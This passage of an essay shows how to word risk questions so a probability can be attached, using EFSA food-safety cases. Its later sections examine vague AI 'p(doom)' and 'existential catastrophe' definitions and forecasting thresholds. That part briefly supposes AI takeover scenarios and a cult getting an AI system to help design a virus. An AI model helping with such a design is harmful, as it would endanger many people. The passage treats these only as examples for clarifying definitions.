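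| Words in the draft | What they leave open | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "X" | All forms of the metal, or only the most toxic one | Total X in all its forms |
| "intake" | What a child swallows, or what the gut absorbs | The amount swallowed |
| "from rice" | Grain only, or also rice cakes, noodles and drinks | Grain, and foods that are more than half rice by dry weight |
| "average" | Over the days of a diet survey, or over the year | The mean over all days of 2027 |
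| "children" | All children, or only those who eat rice | All children, whether or not they eat rice |

The last row may look like pedantry, but it changes the answer a lot. Suppose 40% of children eat rice. The 5% of all children with the highest intake are then the top 12.5% of rice eaters, so the 95th percentile for all children is only the 87.5th percentile for rice eaters. If intake among rice eaters follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a spread of 0.8, their own 95th percentile is higher by a factor of

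exp(0.8 × (1.645 − 1.150)) ≈ 1.5

where 1.645 and 1.150 are the positions of the 95th and 87.5th percentiles on a standard bell curve. Say an assessor's middle estimate of the 95th percentile for all children is 0.3 µg, with a bell-curve uncertainty of 0.5 on the same scale. The probability that it is above 0.5 µg is about 15%. For rice eaters, the middle estimate is 0.45 µg and the probability is about 41%.

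Neither choice is wrong. Counting all children shows how widespread the problem is, while counting only rice eaters protects a minority, such as families who eat rice every day. The choice is for the Commission to make, but it was easy to miss because "children" does not look like a policy term.

The finished question reads:

"If the legal limit of 100 µg of X per kilogram of rice stays in force and sellers comply with it as often as they did in 2025, will the 95th percentile of intake in 2027 be above 0.5 µg per kilogram of body weight per day? Intake means the total X that a child swallows in rice grain and in foods that are more than half rice by dry weight, averaged over all days of 2027. The percentile covers all children aged 3 to 9 living in the EU, whether or not they eat rice."

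This definition is much longer than "Is contaminant X in rice a concern for children?" and too long for a press release. It is also still ambiguous, because "living in the EU" could include or exclude a child who moves away in March. But a few thousand such children won't noticeably change a percentile calculated over 28 million.

### A question EFSA answered

Craig and colleagues also reworded the question in their pesticide assessment. They first asked how great a risk pesticide residues had posed to European consumers between 2014 and 2016 through their combined effect on an enzyme that nerves need. Nobody could settle that question, because "risk" has no unit. For the uncertainty analysis, they instead asked how likely it was that "the MOET for the 99,9th percentile of exposure" in those years was below 100.

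The MOET is the combined margin of exposure. The margin of exposure (MOE) for a single substance is a reference point from toxicology divided by people's exposure. Craig and colleagues used the highest dose at which animal studies had observed no harm. A margin of 100 means that people take in a hundredth of that dose. For several substances with the same effect, the margins combine as

1/MOET = 1/MOE₁ + 1/MOE₂ + … + 1/MOEₙ

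If one pesticide has a margin of 300 and another has a margin of 150, each is comfortably above the threshold on its own. Their combined margin is 1/(1/300 + 1/150) = 100, which is right at the threshold.

The EU's member states, not the assessors, agreed on the threshold in 2018, by analogy with the factor of 100 that toxicologists commonly apply to animal doses. In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, assessors also checked a margin of 500 for pesticides that may cause malformations of the skull and face, because the harm is so severe. According to *Chemical Food Safety in Europe Under the Spotlight*, a review of the EU's system, a result below the threshold means that officials should consider acting. It doesn't mean that anybody is ill.

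The quoted words don't name a population, but Craig and colleagues asked the question separately for each of ten populations, including German adults and Dutch toddlers. They modelled exposure in 24-hour periods, so the percentile is a percentile of person-days.

The wording makes it less obvious whether the question is about the real margin or the calculated one. Member states had agreed on deliberately cautious assumptions for the calculation, which put the combined margin below 100 in eight of the ten populations and at 40 for Dutch toddlers. If the question is about this calculation, the answer for Dutch toddlers is yes. But Craig and colleagues treated it as a question about the real margin, which they judged to be around four to five times higher. For each adult population, they were more than 99% sure that the real margin was not below 100, and they were more than 80% sure even for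 the toddler population they were least sure about. An official who confused the two readings could conclude that most of these groups had margins below 100, when the experts thought it unlikely for any of them.

The assessors also worded the question oddly, asking what the probability would be if they could quantify all the uncertainties and include them in the calculation. That makes the probability sound like a fact that a bigger calculation would uncover, although EFSA's position is that there is no single true uncertainty to find. Asking the experts how sure they were that the real margin was below 100 would have been simpler. The event is well-defined with either wording.

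### Defining a property by its test

Nobody can directly measure a margin of exposure or genotoxicity. For these, Benford and colleagues allow the third form of definition, the official procedure, which specifies the data assessors must have and the criteria for interpreting them.

Genotoxicity testing normally begins with bacteria and cultured cells, followed by animal tests if the results are positive. These tests can help answer the question "Does substance Y meet EFSA's criteria for being genotoxic?" But most people who ask whether Y is genotoxic want to know whether it damages DNA in people, and the two answers can differ. Y may test positive in cultured cells but be harmless in people because the liver breaks it down before it reaches the cells it could damage. Or Y may damage the gut but never reach the bone marrow, where a common animal test looks for damage, so that test would not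 detect it.

A made-up calculation shows how far apart the two questions can be. Suppose experts think there is a 10% probability that Y damages DNA in people who eat it. Suppose also that the procedure flags 85% of the substances that do so and 20% of those that don't. The probability that Y meets the criteria is then

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26.5%

The probability that Y meets the criteria, 26.5%, is more than twice the probability that it damages DNA in people. If Y meets the criteria, the probability that it damages DNA in people rises to 0.085/0.265 = 32%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 2%. The test result is therefore useful evidence about DNA damage in people, but it is a different event.

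The margin of exposure has a similar problem, because it depends on which doses a laboratory tested. Suppose a substance harms rats at 25 mg per kilogram of body weight but not at 10 mg. A laboratory that tests 1, 5 and 25 mg will report 5 mg as the highest dose without harm, and one that tests 1, 10 and 25 mg will report 10 mg. If people take in 0.08 mg per kilogram, the margins are 62.5 and 125, so the choice of test doses alone can determine whether the margin exceeds 100. A definition by procedure should therefore state which study supplies the dose.

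The definition should also state which version of the procedure applies. EFSA (2025) listed five documents that make up its approach to genotoxicity, published between 2011 and 2023. In the second, from 2017, its Scientific Committee recommended that laboratories stop using one of the animal tests. A substance could therefore have passed under the 2011 document based on a test that EFSA no longer recommends. The agenda of EFSA's *Scientific Committee 130th Plenary meeting* (2026) included first readings of new drafts on both genotoxicity and the margin of exposure, so more changes are coming. EFSA is revising its 2005 opinion on the margin of exposure partly to address "ambiguities that have arisen over time", according to the minutes of its *Scientific Committee 129th Plenary meeting* (2026). If a question for 2028 refers to "EFSA's criteria" without a date, its meaning could change before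 anyone answers it.

Even if the question names the version, two panels could apply the same document to the same data and disagree, because assessors still have to weigh conflicting studies. "Genotoxic" also covers substances that officials treat differently. EFSA (2025) assumes no safe threshold for substances that react directly with DNA. For some substances that damage DNA indirectly, such as by blocking its repair, assessors can use a practical threshold and calculate a margin of exposure. If that distinction will decide how officials treat Y, the assessors should ask whether Y reacts directly with DNA.

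It is still often fine to define an event by the result of a test procedure instead of by the property the procedure is meant to detect. The clearest case is when the decision itself depends on the procedure. If a rule bans the sale of any additive that meets certain criteria, officials need to know whether Y meets them. Substitution is also reasonable when the people who wrote the procedure have checked how often it misses harmful substances, officials have accepted that rate, and nothing about the case is unusual. If people turn Y into a breakdown product that rats don't make, the case is unusual, and assessors should return to the question of how Y affects people. They should also be wary if manufacturers can choose or adjust substances to pass the tests, a problem that also occurs with AI benchmarks.

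The consequences of a mistake matter too. A false alarm about a new sweetener does the public very little harm, because people can go on using the old ones. So officials may be happy to refuse it at a 32% probability that it harms people's DNA, and they can do so without working out that number. But if Y turns up in rice, a false alarm could lead millions of families to give up a cheap staple. Officials then need the probability that Y harms people at the amounts they eat, and "Y meets the criteria" is only part of the evidence for that probability.

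When assessors do make the substitution, they should name the procedure in the conclusion, as in "Y meets EFSA's 2011 criteria for genotoxicity", and add a sentence on what this implies for people. If they shorten it to "Y is genotoxic", most readers will take it to mean that Y can damage their own DNA.

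## Testing the wording and attaching a probability

The people who write a definition are badly placed to test it, because they already know what they meant. Somebody else should try to use it before the experts assign any probabilities.

EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), a manual for obtaining probabilities from groups of experts, includes an invented case. Border inspectors find a disease-causing bacterium in a food from outside the EU, and other consignments may carry it too. Suppose officials then ask, "Will this food cause an outbreak in the EU in 2027?"

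### Settling invented outcomes

A drafter can test this question by inventing things that might happen in 2027, some of them close to the line between yes and no, and asking people who had no part in the drafting to settle them. The readers work alone, with only the written question to go on. "Can't tell" counts against the wording, because a question that passes the clairvoyance test needs no clarification. A doctor, a customs officer and a lawyer might settle six outcomes like this:

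| Invented outcome | Doctor | Customs officer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty people in four EU countries fall ill with the strain that inspectors found at the border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two people in one household fall ill after sharing the food | No | No | Yes |
| Thirty people fall ill after eating the food, but nobody tests them | Yes | Can't tell | No |
| Canadian tourists eat the food in Spain and fall ill after flying home | Yes | No | Can't tell |
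| Sixty people eat the food in December 2027 and fall ill in January 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspectors find the bacterium in shops, but nobody falls ill | No | No | No |

The lawyer counts the household's illness as a food-borne outbreak because a 2003 EU directive requires only two linked cases. The other two were thinking of a larger outbreak. The remaining disputes are about proof of the cause, where people fall ill, and which date counts.

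Four disputes out of six sounds terrible, but the count means little by itself, because the drafter chose hard cases on purpose. It is more useful to ask how probable it is that the real outcome will be one the readers dispute. Two readings of a question give the same answer for every other outcome, so

|P(yes on reading 1) − P(yes on reading 2)| ≤ P(the two readings give different answers)

If the experts give a 0.1% probability that the answer will depend on tourists, then settling the tourist case can't move anyone's probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the drafter can leave the wording as it is. But if they give a 30% probability that the number of linked cases will be between 2 and 49, the definition has to specify how many cases make an outbreak.

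The choice of readers also matters, because members of one panel may share the same habits. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) include at least one subject expert on the team who helps word the questions but does not answer them. That person is an obvious first reader, but a hospital doctor or a Commission official will probably notice different faults in the questions.

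For ideas about which outcomes to invent, drafters can use a list by Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman. In "A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology" (2002), they separate uncertainty about facts from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the words people use. They describe five kinds, and the outbreak question could contain all of them:

- Vagueness, where a term has borderline cases. Two sick people may or may not be an outbreak.
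- Context dependence, where the meaning changes with the setting. A "large" outbreak in a village would be a small one in Germany.
- Ambiguity, where a word has separate meanings. A "confirmed" case may be one that a doctor diagnosed or one that a laboratory tested.
- Underspecificity, where a needed detail is missing. "In the EU" could refer to where people eat the food or where they fall ill.
- Indeterminacy of theoretical terms, where scientists may later change what a term covers. Better genetic tests could split what is now "the same strain" into two.

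A numerical cut-off removes vagueness but not the other four problems. The cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, since it separates 49 cases from 50.

Forecasting platforms, the websites where people predict public events for points or money, have to actually settle their questions. On Metaculus, each question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it as yes or no, and often with fine print for awkward cases. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them.

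That distinction also helps with the invented outcomes. A hypothetical study could fill the gap in the record by testing the thirty untested patients, but no study could settle whether two people count as an outbreak. EFSA's assessors therefore don't need to specify how to treat the thirty patients if the question is about what the food caused rather than what a laboratory confirmed. A platform does, because it has to pay out on the existing record.

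In 2025, users of Polymarket, a real-money prediction platform, traded more than $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers without a tie, which some news outlets called a suit. After a long dispute, the question settled as no. More evidence would not have helped, because everybody could see the photographs, but a drafter who had tested the wording on a few invented outfits might have noticed that the meaning of "suit" was unclear.

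### Asking experts to restate the question

A separate check is needed to confirm that the experts who will supply the numbers understand the question. EFSA warns that experts who do not understand the model behind a question may give judgements that don't match what the quantity they are estimating means in that model.

For example, the assessors in its invented case calculate how much of the bacterium is in the food when people eat it by multiplying the amount at the border by a growth factor for transport and storage. Nobody has measured that factor, so they ask experts for it. Suppose two consignments of equal size arrive. One has 10 bacteria per gram, which multiply 21-fold to 210. The other has 90 per gram and stays at 90. What is the average growth factor?

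Averaging the two factors gives (21 + 1)/2 = 11. Dividing the average final amount by the average starting amount gives 150/50 = 3. The correct input for the model is 3, because 50 × 3 = 150. If an expert supplies 11, the model predicts 550 bacteria per gram, almost four times the correct amount. Two experts could agree about every lorry and refrigerator on the route and still give these two answers.

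The person running the session can catch this by asking each expert, before anyone gives numbers, to write down in their own words what the quantity is and how they would calculate it from complete records. For a yes/no question, the experts would write down the minimum that would have to happen for the answer to be yes.

How clear the written question must be on its own depends on the elicitation method. Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)*, report on 12 courses they ran for EFSA's staff and experts. In the Sheffield method, the experts meet and discuss their judgements, which makes it easier to check that they understand the question. In Cooke's method, they do not discuss their judgements, so any misunderstanding has to be found during the initial training and briefing. In the Delphi method, the experts answer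 in writing over several rounds and see each other's anonymised judgements. EFSA's manual includes a pilot survey in this method, which is the natural point to collect restatements of the question.

*Review of SEE guidelines* compares 16 guidelines for structured expert elicitation from 1990 to 2018. It lists five that recommend clear and well-defined questions and eight that explicitly recommend a pilot. Only one includes a test of whether experts understand the question, and only one recommends recording the definitions.

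There isn't much evidence about how well these checks work. Hanea and colleagues write that researchers have tested some elicitation advice, while other advice rests on practicality or has no support. Janet Carey and Mark Burgman's "Linguistic uncertainty in qualitative risk analysis and how to minimize it" (2008) provides some evidence on wording. In their workshops, groups rated the likelihood and consequences of hazards, discussed them with a facilitator, and rated them again. The groups' agreement about how to rank the hazards changed over the process. But people who discuss wording also hear each other's evidence, so the change can't be attributed to the wording alone. A cleaner experiment would give the vague question to half of a group of experts and the reworded question to the other half, then compare the spread of their estimates.

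### Two assessors who both say 20%

Suppose the officials leave "outbreak" undefined, and two assessors don't know whether it means at least two linked cases or at least fifty. Each assessor estimates a probability under each reading, weights the two probabilities by how plausible the readings seem, and reports the average.

| | At least 50 cases | At least 2 cases | Weight on the 50-case reading | Reported probability |
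|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 5% | 35% | 50% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20% |
| Assessor B | 15% | 40% | 80% | 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20% |

They appear to agree perfectly, and the group would probably move on. But neither thinks that 20% is the probability of any actual event, and B thinks an outbreak of fifty cases is three times as probable as A does. If the Commission would stop imports when that probability is above 10%, it would allow the food in on A's figure but not on B's.

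Assessors who agree about the evidence can also report different probabilities. A third assessor might have the same view of the evidence as A but put 80% of the weight on the 50-case reading, as B does. This assessor would report 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%, and the group would look for a disagreement about bacteria when there was none.

The 20% combines three numbers, and nobody can recover them from it. Surveys that ask for the probability of an AI "catastrophe" have the same problem. Benford and colleagues prefer numbers to words partly because assessors who judge the uncertainty differently may choose the same word without noticing that they differ. This can happen with numbers too if the question is vague.

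### Choosing a range

The officials now reply that they are worried about hospitals, so "outbreak" will mean at least fifty linked cases. The experts can give a probability, and it doesn't have to be exact. Benford and colleagues recommend a scale of approximate probabilities, adapted from the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The middle term, "about as likely as not", covers 33% to 66%. The other eight terms come in pairs, one for a probable answer and one for an improbable one.

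| Probability | Term | Probability | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Almost certain | 0–1% | Almost impossible |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely | 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 90–95% | Very likely | 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 66–90% | Likely | 10–33% | Unlikely |

Assessors can also use "more likely than not" for any probability above 50%, combine neighbouring ranges, or use their own. Those who are very unsure can start with 0–100% and rule out the parts that the evidence makes implausible. If they can't rule out anything, they report the answer as inconclusive or unknown.

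Assessors should choose a term by its probability range, because the words are there only to help readers. The range must always appear beside the term, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)", and assessors can't use the term for any other range. EFSA's working group used terms with ranges in this way in *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. Its members discussed the analyses and the weaknesses of the data, then agreed on ranges by consensus rather than calculating them precisely.

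According to Benford and colleagues, experts who give 66–90% instead of 80% think they would end up somewhere in that range if they took the time to be precise. Hanea and colleagues point out that the outcome of a one-off event, such as this one in 2027, can't show whether 66–90% was the right range, so critics complain that such bounds have no operational definition. Hanea and colleagues still advise asking for the bounds, because thinking about them may improve the expert's best estimate, though they call this a sensible guess that researchers haven't tested enough. They would use only the best estimate in later calculations.

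Oddly, EFSA requires the event to be well-defined, but the range around its probability isn't. The gap does little harm if officials treat the range as a rough statement of what the experts think.

### A probability is not a share of people

The scale is for uncertainty about an answer. Benford and colleagues tell assessors not to use it for the proportion of people who exceed a limit or fall ill. Assessors can write "It is likely (66–90% probability) that more than 1% of consignments carry the bacterium", but they should not shorten this to "Contamination is likely (66–90%)", because some readers will think that most consignments are contaminated.

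People make this mistake even with familiar forecasts. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, in "A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow" (2005), asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. New York was the only city where most chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by the answer that it would rain in 30% of the area.

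The difference matters for decisions. Suppose a million people eat a food. In one case, scientists are sure it harms 5% of them. In the other, there is a 5% probability that it harms everybody and a 95% probability that it harms nobody. The expected number of victims is 50,000 either way. But in the first case officials know that 50,000 people will be harmed, and more research won't change that. In the second, the number is probably zero, and a good study could show whether it is before anyone decides on a ban.

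Both kinds of percentage can appear in one calculation. In the intake example, Benford and colleagues multiply concentration by consumption. They combine a probability below 10% that concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg with a probability below 5% that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day, and get a probability below 15% that intake exceeds 2 mg a day. If the two uncertainties are independent, the bound is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%, so not knowing whether they are independent raises the bound by only half a percentage point.

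The true figure may be much lower than the 15% ceiling, because somebody who eats a tiny amount of a badly contaminated food still takes in less than 2 mg. The ceiling also rises with every input, so six inputs with 5% each give 30%, which may be too loose to use. Assessors can try other pairs of limits that multiply to 2, such as 8 mg/kg and 0.25 kg, and keep whichever pair gives the lowest total.

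Those are single quantities. If concentration and consumption vary from day to day and from person to person, suppose the same probabilities apply to their 95th percentiles. If neither percentile exceeds its limit, concentration is above 10 mg/kg on at most 5% of person-days, and consumption is above 0.2 kg on at most 5%. Intake is then above 2 mg on at most 10% of person-days. So the probability that intake exceeds 2 mg on more than 10% of person-days is below 15%. The 15% describes the assessors' uncertainty and the 10% is a share of person-days, so a report that gives only one of them, or swaps them, is wrong.

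### When the question still fails

Most failures are easy to fix. The officials explain what they need, and the drafter rewrites the question, as with the fifty cases. If one official handles recalls and cares about two linked cases, while another plans hospital capacity and cares about fifty, the drafter can split the question in two. Assessor A would then report 35% for two cases and 5% for fifty, and nobody would have to guess at weights.

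Some questions can't be defined well enough to be given a probability. For example, if the officials also want to know whether the bacterium will cause "disruption to trade", and nobody can agree on what would count, the assessors should give no probability for it. Benford and colleagues list what to report about an uncertainty that stays unquantified: which part of the assessment it affects, what causes it, how it affects the result (but not by how much), why the assessors couldn't quantify it, what they assumed about it, and what might reduce it.

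The ban on using "likely" and "unlikely" without a probability applies here, and it also covers words about size, such as "minor" and "negligible". Benford and colleagues add that assessors who feel able to use such a word have a view, and should go back and include it in the probability. This advice can also help when a question is undefined. A panel member who insists that disruption to trade is unlikely must have some idea of what that disruption would be, and writing it down may supply the missing definition.

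An acceptable report might read, "There is a 1–5% probability of at least fifty linked cases. We give no probability for disruption to trade because the request does not define disruption. Our conclusions assume that there is none." The report should not use "inconclusive" for both undefined questions and questions without evidence, because the first kind requires a conversation with the officials and the second requires more research.

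EFSA had incomplete evidence when it issued its 2008 statement on melamine, an industrial chemical that had turned up in Chinese milk products. In a high-exposure scenario, people's estimated intake exceeded the tolerable amount. Benford and colleagues recount that EFSA reported this and added that it did not know whether such a scenario might occur in Europe. The Commission could see what the conclusion depended on. Without that caveat, many readers would have assumed either that Europeans were in danger or that the scenario was far-fetched.

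### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Andy Stirling objects that probabilities require a full list of possible outcomes, a condition that would rule out most numerical probabilities in a new or complex problem. Benford and colleagues are clearly right to reject this objection for yes/no questions, because "no" covers everything that isn't "yes", including things nobody has thought of. An expert can judge how likely it is that there will be fifty linked cases without listing everything else that might happen in 2027.

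They also warn assessors not to underestimate the probability of the other answers when these are lumped together. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge an event more probable when its parts are spelled out. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in "Support Theory" (1994), asked one group of students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Another group gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%.

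An expert who pictures five ways for an outbreak to happen, but thinks of "no outbreak" as one undivided thing, will probably give too high a probability. The remedy is to list the ways an outbreak could fail to happen as well, such as the bacterium dying in cold storage, inspectors stopping the next consignment, or people cooking the food thoroughly. Conversely, the probability will be too low if nobody thinks of one of the ways an outbreak could happen, such as a wholesaler grinding the food into a spice mix that people eat raw.

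Stirling's objection is stronger for questions with several answers, such as "Where does the bacterium multiply: in the lorry, in the warehouse or in the shop?" The bacterium could instead multiply in home refrigerators, in which case every listed answer would be wrong, so their probabilities should not add up to 100%. Adding "somewhere else" makes the list complete, but experts will tend to give that answer too low a probability.

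He is also right that a probability can't account for surprises the assessors don't suspect. EFSA doesn't claim otherwise. Benford and colleagues call every assessment conditional on current knowledge, and suggest that decision-makers might treat a novel hazard differently from one scientists have studied for decades. A 5% for a bacterium laboratories have studied since the 1950s deserves more trust than a 5% for one they identified last year, but officials can't tell this from the number alone. Assessors can help by reporting how long scientists have studied the hazard and how often the findings have surprised them.

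## Applying the test to "catastrophe" and "existential catastrophe"

People who argue about the dangers of AI often quote a number called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put his at 50%. It is much harder to find out what event such a number refers to than it was for the 5% in the cereal case.

### P(doom)

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a paper about where AI development may lead, defines p(doom) in two ways on the same page. In the main text, it is the risk that humanity goes extinct after losing control of superintelligent AI. In a footnote from Wikipedia, it is the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" as a result of AI, which could include a permanent world dictatorship that kills nobody. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers,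 some people also use "doom" for permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but don't control their future.

A clairvoyant would also need to know whether doom has to happen by 2100, and whether AI counts as the cause if two countries fight a nuclear war over a chip factory and no AI system takes part. The clairvoyant would also have to know whether the probability assumes that somebody builds superintelligent AI. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it this century, a 40% chance of doom if they do, and no chance otherwise, the researcher could honestly give a p(doom) of 40% with that assumption or 0.5 × 40% = 20% without it.

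The public statements behind these numbers are often vaguer still. In 2023, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites both statements as evidence that experts take the threat from misaligned AI seriously. But an engineered plague that killed 300 million people could fit Amodei's description, even if no misaligned AI were involved and civilization recovered within a generation.

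*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents Amodei's figure as a p(doom), alongside a 5% estimate from Metaculus forecasters for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. As worded, the Metaculus estimate would also cover extinction caused by an asteroid.

### Humanity's potential

Philosophers have tried to define existential catastrophe more carefully. In 2013 Nick Bostrom defined it as intelligent life from Earth either dying out too early or permanently losing most of its "potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the probability of such a catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, of which AI accounts for about ten percentage points.

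*The Economics of p(doom)* misstates Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate also includes a collapse without recovery and a permanent dictatorship, and it covers a period about twenty years longer.

Even with its definition attached, the number depends on value judgements, as the word "safe" does in a food assessment. Suppose that by 2090 AI systems run every government. Ten billion people are healthy and rich, but their votes change nothing important, and nobody ever settles another planet. A clairvoyant with a complete record of the next billion years would still have to ask whether a rich life without power is worse than a poorer life with it, and whether the empty planets count as a loss.

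The clairvoyant would also have to know what humanity would have achieved if the AI systems had not taken over. Assessors could at least imagine a trial that assigns the cereal limit to some regions and not to others, but it is hard to imagine a trial for humanity's whole future because there is only one humanity.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves considers three meanings of "potential" in definitions of the term. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, then nothing destroys it, because even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in theory bring people back. If it means how well things would go if humanity always chose the best course, then a permanent dictatorship may not reduce it, since the problem with a dictatorship is that humanity doesn't choose that course. Greaves concludes that the word works only if it means the expected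 value of the future, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Writers could then drop "potential" and refer to expected value directly.

### Before the fact and after the fact

That leaves a choice about when to judge the loss. An after-the-fact definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it really does bring about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. A before-the-fact definition counts it if it removes a large fraction of the expected value, given the evidence at the time. One way to write the before-the-fact version is

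E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where V is the value of the future, C is the event in question, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% for α and considers 50% reasonable too.

Suppose a free future is worth 100 points, a permanent dictatorship 5 and extinction 0. An observer initially assigns an 80% probability to a free future and 20% to extinction, so the expected value is 80. Then a dictator uses AI to take over the world, and the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that rebels will restore freedom. The expected value falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, a loss of 70%. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

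If the rebels win after ten years, there was no existential catastrophe on the after-the-fact definition, because ten bad years are a tiny part of the whole future, but there was one on the before-the-fact definition with α at 50%, and humanity was lucky to recover. Two historians with identical records would disagree about whether an existential catastrophe happened if they used different definitions.

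The after-the-fact version is easier for a clairvoyant to apply, because it partly depends on how long the dictatorship lasted, which is an ordinary fact. It still requires a value scale and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. It also has a strange consequence. In Greaves's example, if helping a stranger across the road changes who gets born, and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe.

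The before-the-fact version avoids this, because nobody could have foreseen it. But the clairvoyant then needs to know what the evidence supported at the time, and knowing the future doesn't help with that. Greaves thinks there is a fact about what the evidence supported, even if people find it hard to work out. If probabilities are personal judgements, as EFSA holds, then whether the takeover was a catastrophe depends on whose probabilities at the time are used.

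The calculation can also misclassify news as a catastrophe. Suppose the dictatorship is impossible to overthrow, but the public learns this only after thirty years. Their estimate of the future's expected value then collapses, so the formula counts the news report itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's remedy is to ask what would change if the report were made to happen while everything before it stayed the same. The dictatorship would be just as secure, so the report counts as harmless. The remedy works, but few people who answer a survey about existential catastrophe will have considered it.

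| Definition | What a clairvoyant would still have to ask |
|---|---|
| No living human on 1 January 2101 | Almost nothing |
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life | What counts as premature, and which machines are sentient |
| Loss of a large fraction of the future's value | How to measure value, how large the fraction is, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Loss of a large fraction of its expected value | All of that except what would have happened otherwise, and also whose probabilities to use |

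Greaves includes sentient life in the wider definition of extinction because humanity's replacement by equally sentient successors need not be a disaster. With AI, this definition may again fail the test. If machines replaced people in 2090, a clairvoyant who knows everything measurable might still not know whether the machines are sentient.

Some philosophers also deny that extinction would be enormously bad, for example because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. They can still give a probability for the first row of the table, but they would need a different benchmark for the last two rows, because the formula measures every loss against extinction.

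### Thresholds in forecasting studies

Forecasters have mostly avoided the question of value by counting people and money. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The contest was between specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction, so nobody would have to establish whether the last person had died.

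A clairvoyant could answer both questions almost immediately, but might ask whether ordinary deaths count towards the 10%. About 62 million people die each year, or 310 million in five years, out of a population of about 8.3 billion. A disaster would have to kill about 520 million people to reach the threshold if all deaths count, or 830 million if only deaths from the disaster count. The gap will widen as the world's population ages and its death rate rises.

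The five-year window also excludes slow disasters. If something killed an extra 1% of the population every year for thirty years, roughly a quarter of humanity would die from it, but deaths in any five-year period would stay below 10%, even with ordinary deaths included. At the other threshold, a few isolated islands could keep the population above 5,000 after civilisation had ended everywhere else.

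In spring 2023, FRI ran a smaller study that also tried to cover collapse. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts as unrecoverable only if world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million consecutive years starting before 2100. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion.

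This passes EFSA's test literally, since everyone can imagine observing the world for a million years, but no forecaster will ever learn the result. Even the meaning of "human" becomes unclear over such a long time, because our species is only about 300,000 years old. If the population fell to 500,000 in 2090, and after 400,000 years its descendants had become a different species numbering billions, the human population would still be below one million.

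The definition also leaves out some of what worried Bostrom and Ord. A permanent dictatorship over ten billion productive people doesn't meet either threshold, and neither does the world of 2090 in which people are rich and powerless. Greaves accepts that replacing a value judgement with a description usually narrows a definition, and that whoever does it relies on their own beliefs about which cases matter. Here, FRI's organisers chose which cases to count. They did so openly, as toxicologists do when they publish a reference dose, so anyone who fears dictatorship more than collapse can see that the question leaves dictatorship out.

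None of these thresholds settles whether AI caused the disaster. The forecasters had to judge that too, which requires an attribution rule specifying when an outcome counts as caused by a given thing. Suppose that in 2060 a cult asks an AI system to help design a virus and grows it by hand, and the virus kills a billion people because governments had closed their vaccine factories. This may be an AI catastrophe if the rule is "it would not have happened without AI", but it may not be if the rule is "AI was the main cause".

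The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on an expert survey from May and June 2026. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the routes that don't involve AI as substantial risks of their own. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI assuming rapid progress in AI, and about 30% assuming slow progress. The two groups may expect different futures, but they may also use "AI-related" differently, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

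### Thresholds in law

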